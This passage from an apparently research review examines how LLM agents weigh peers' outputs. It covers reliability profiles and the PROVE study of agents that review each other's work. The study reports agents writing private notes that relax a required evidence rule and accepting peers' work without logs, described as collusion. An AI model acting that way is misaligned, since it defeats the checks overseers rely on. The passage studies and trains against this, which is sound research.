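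In the main version, the model ends the first stage by naming the most trustworthy peer. During training, it earns a reward of 1 for naming the right peer and 0 otherwise, and a separate reward for a correct final answer. Separating the stages matters because, when the researchers added the naming reward to a single-stage version, the model used the current answers to guess which peer was reliable. Its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%.

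In the hardest test, one peer gave correct answers and three argued for wrong ones. The table shows percent accuracy on 90 MMLU-Pro questions. The researchers trained only the two Qwen models, and the others followed the two-stage procedure without training.

| Model | Alone | Peers without history | Peers with profiles | Profiles, but the reliable peer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 70.0 | 78.9 | 90.0 | 65.6 |
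| Qwen3 8B | 71.1 | 71.1 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6 | 87.8 | 98.9 | 65.6 |

The profiles helped every model in the table, but training doesn't explain these gains. With profiles, each of the two Qwen models scored the same before training as after, 90.0% for one and 82.2% for the other. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, training raised their scores by 12.5 and 5 points. That test had only 40 questions, so the gains amount to five questions for one model and two for the other.

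The last column shows the harm in relying on a peer's good record. When the peer that had always been right gave a wrong answer, four of the five models did worse than they had alone. GPT-5-mini lost much less, perhaps because it checked the answers more carefully itself.

Profiles raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by 11.1 points when the reliable peer was right. When that peer was wrong, they lowered it by an estimated 22.2 points compared with reading the peers without history. This estimate assumes that the model's accuracy without history doesn't depend on which peer is right. On the same assumption, profiles would lower accuracy overall if the "reliable" peer were wrong in more than about a third of cases.

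The benefit was also smaller when all the peers were trying to answer correctly. For the six larger models, profiles added between zero and four correct answers out of 90 on MMLU-Pro. The procedure worked with two to four peers and with histories of different lengths, and it helped strong models without training. But the trained models practised on questions from the same datasets as the test, so these results don't show whether their training transfers to new tasks.

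### Withholding acceptance until evidence arrives

An agent's past record doesn't show that a particular piece of its work is right. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to accept a peer's work only after receiving the evidence that a rule requires.

One study used a game in which two agents work together for ten episodes. In each episode, each agent completes a task and then reviews the other's work. The rule is to accept the work only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls, and otherwise to reject it. In the main condition, the logs are too long to send, so the agents should always reject.

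The game's feedback undermines the rule because it marks a verdict as correct if the model accepts work that is right or rejects work that is wrong. The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved about 87% of its tasks, so at 10 points per correct verdict, accepting everything without checking would earn about 8.7 points on average, and rejecting everything about 1.3.

Agents follow the rule at first, but after feedback marks a few rejections as wrong, they write themselves private notes that relax it. In the untrained pairs, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes. The researchers call this collusion, though it doesn't require any intent to deceive.

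An extra penalty for accepting bad work would have to be very large to change this. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, with an additional penalty λ for accepting bad work. If the peer is right with probability p, blind acceptance pays better unless

λ ≥ (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty λ must be larger when the peer is more competent. It has to be about 11 at p = 0.87 and 36 at p = 0.95.

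Luo and colleagues instead made the training reward depend on whether the log had arrived:

| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work right | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Rejection is always better without the log, however reliable the peer is. When the agents can exchange logs, a correct verdict gets a higher reward than a rejection without evidence, so rejecting everything isn't the best policy.

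Training also rewarded an agent's messages and private notes based on the verdicts they affected, and its own work for being correct. After four rounds of training, agents completed 86.7% of their own tasks with the reward for correct work and 80.8% without it.

The full training took 12 rounds and only 192 interactions of six episodes each. On ten new task sequences, the collusion rate fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5% (95% confidence interval for the change: −5.2 to +4.0 points).

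The trained agent also rarely accepted without the log when its partner was untrained. It did so in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent with an untrained partner. The partner didn't learn from the trained agent's example and still accepted without the log 69.0% of the time.

### Did the reviewers get better at finding bad work?

The trained agents were supposed to reject everything in the main condition, so it can't show whether they distinguished good work from bad. The second condition, where the agents could send complete logs, is a better test. Once a complete log arrived, trained and untrained agents accepted equally often, at about 92%. The trained agents relied on logs more, but still accepted without a complete one in 33.0% of verdicts, compared with 47.5% for untrained agents. Many of those acceptances followed a log that was nearly complete or in a slightly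 different format.

Across both conditions, the share of verdicts that accepted bad work fell from 9.8% to 4.0%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the main condition, where the agents rejected almost everything. The published rates imply the following counts for the second condition, with 200 verdicts for each model:

| Reviewer | Bad work rejected | Good work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8 of 26 | 169 of 174 |
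| Trained | 13 of 28 | 159 of 172 |

The trained agents found more of the bad work but also rejected more of the good, and their correct verdicts fell slightly, from 177 to 172. These numbers are small, and the rule requires agents to reject even good work if it lacks evidence. The results show that training made agents much better at following the rule but did not clearly improve how well they judged the work.

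The trained model still followed the rule fairly well when details of the game changed. Collusion stayed between 0 and 1.7% when the researchers reworded the rule, or halved or doubled the message length limit. It also stayed rare in the last four episodes, beyond the six-episode length used in training. But the researchers trained only one model, on one kind of rule, and a program could check whether the evidence had arrived, whereas many claims need evidence that takes judgement to assess.

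Greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91.5% of its tasks in the same game, more than any other model compared, yet its pairs colluded in 82.0% of episodes. The same training has not yet been tested on a model that strong.

### From one decision to a whole chain

None of these studies measures how many errors reach the end of a long chain. The 2024 work on balanced training comes closest because it measured a team's final accuracy, but the team had only two models. Song and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, score a single answer that a model gives after reading several peers' output. Luo and colleagues follow agents for ten episodes, but each episode brings new tasks, so the agents don't build on work they accepted earlier.

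Training a model to resist wrong messages could increase errors over a long chain if it also makes the model reject correct ones. In the earlier example, each model corrected 30% of the wrong claims it read and made 5% of the correct ones wrong, so the share of wrong claims approached about 14%. If training raised the correction rate to 40% without changing the 5% rate, that share would fall to about 11%. If training also raised the 5% rate to 10%, the share would rise to 20%.

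Rejection also has a downside that the game leaves out, because its agents move on to the next episode. In a pipeline, another model would have to redo the work, find the missing evidence or continue without it. Researchers could test the training directly by planting wrong figures in a chain like Singh and Pawar's, running the chain with trained and untrained models, and counting how many wrong figures reach the final report and how many correct ones disappear.
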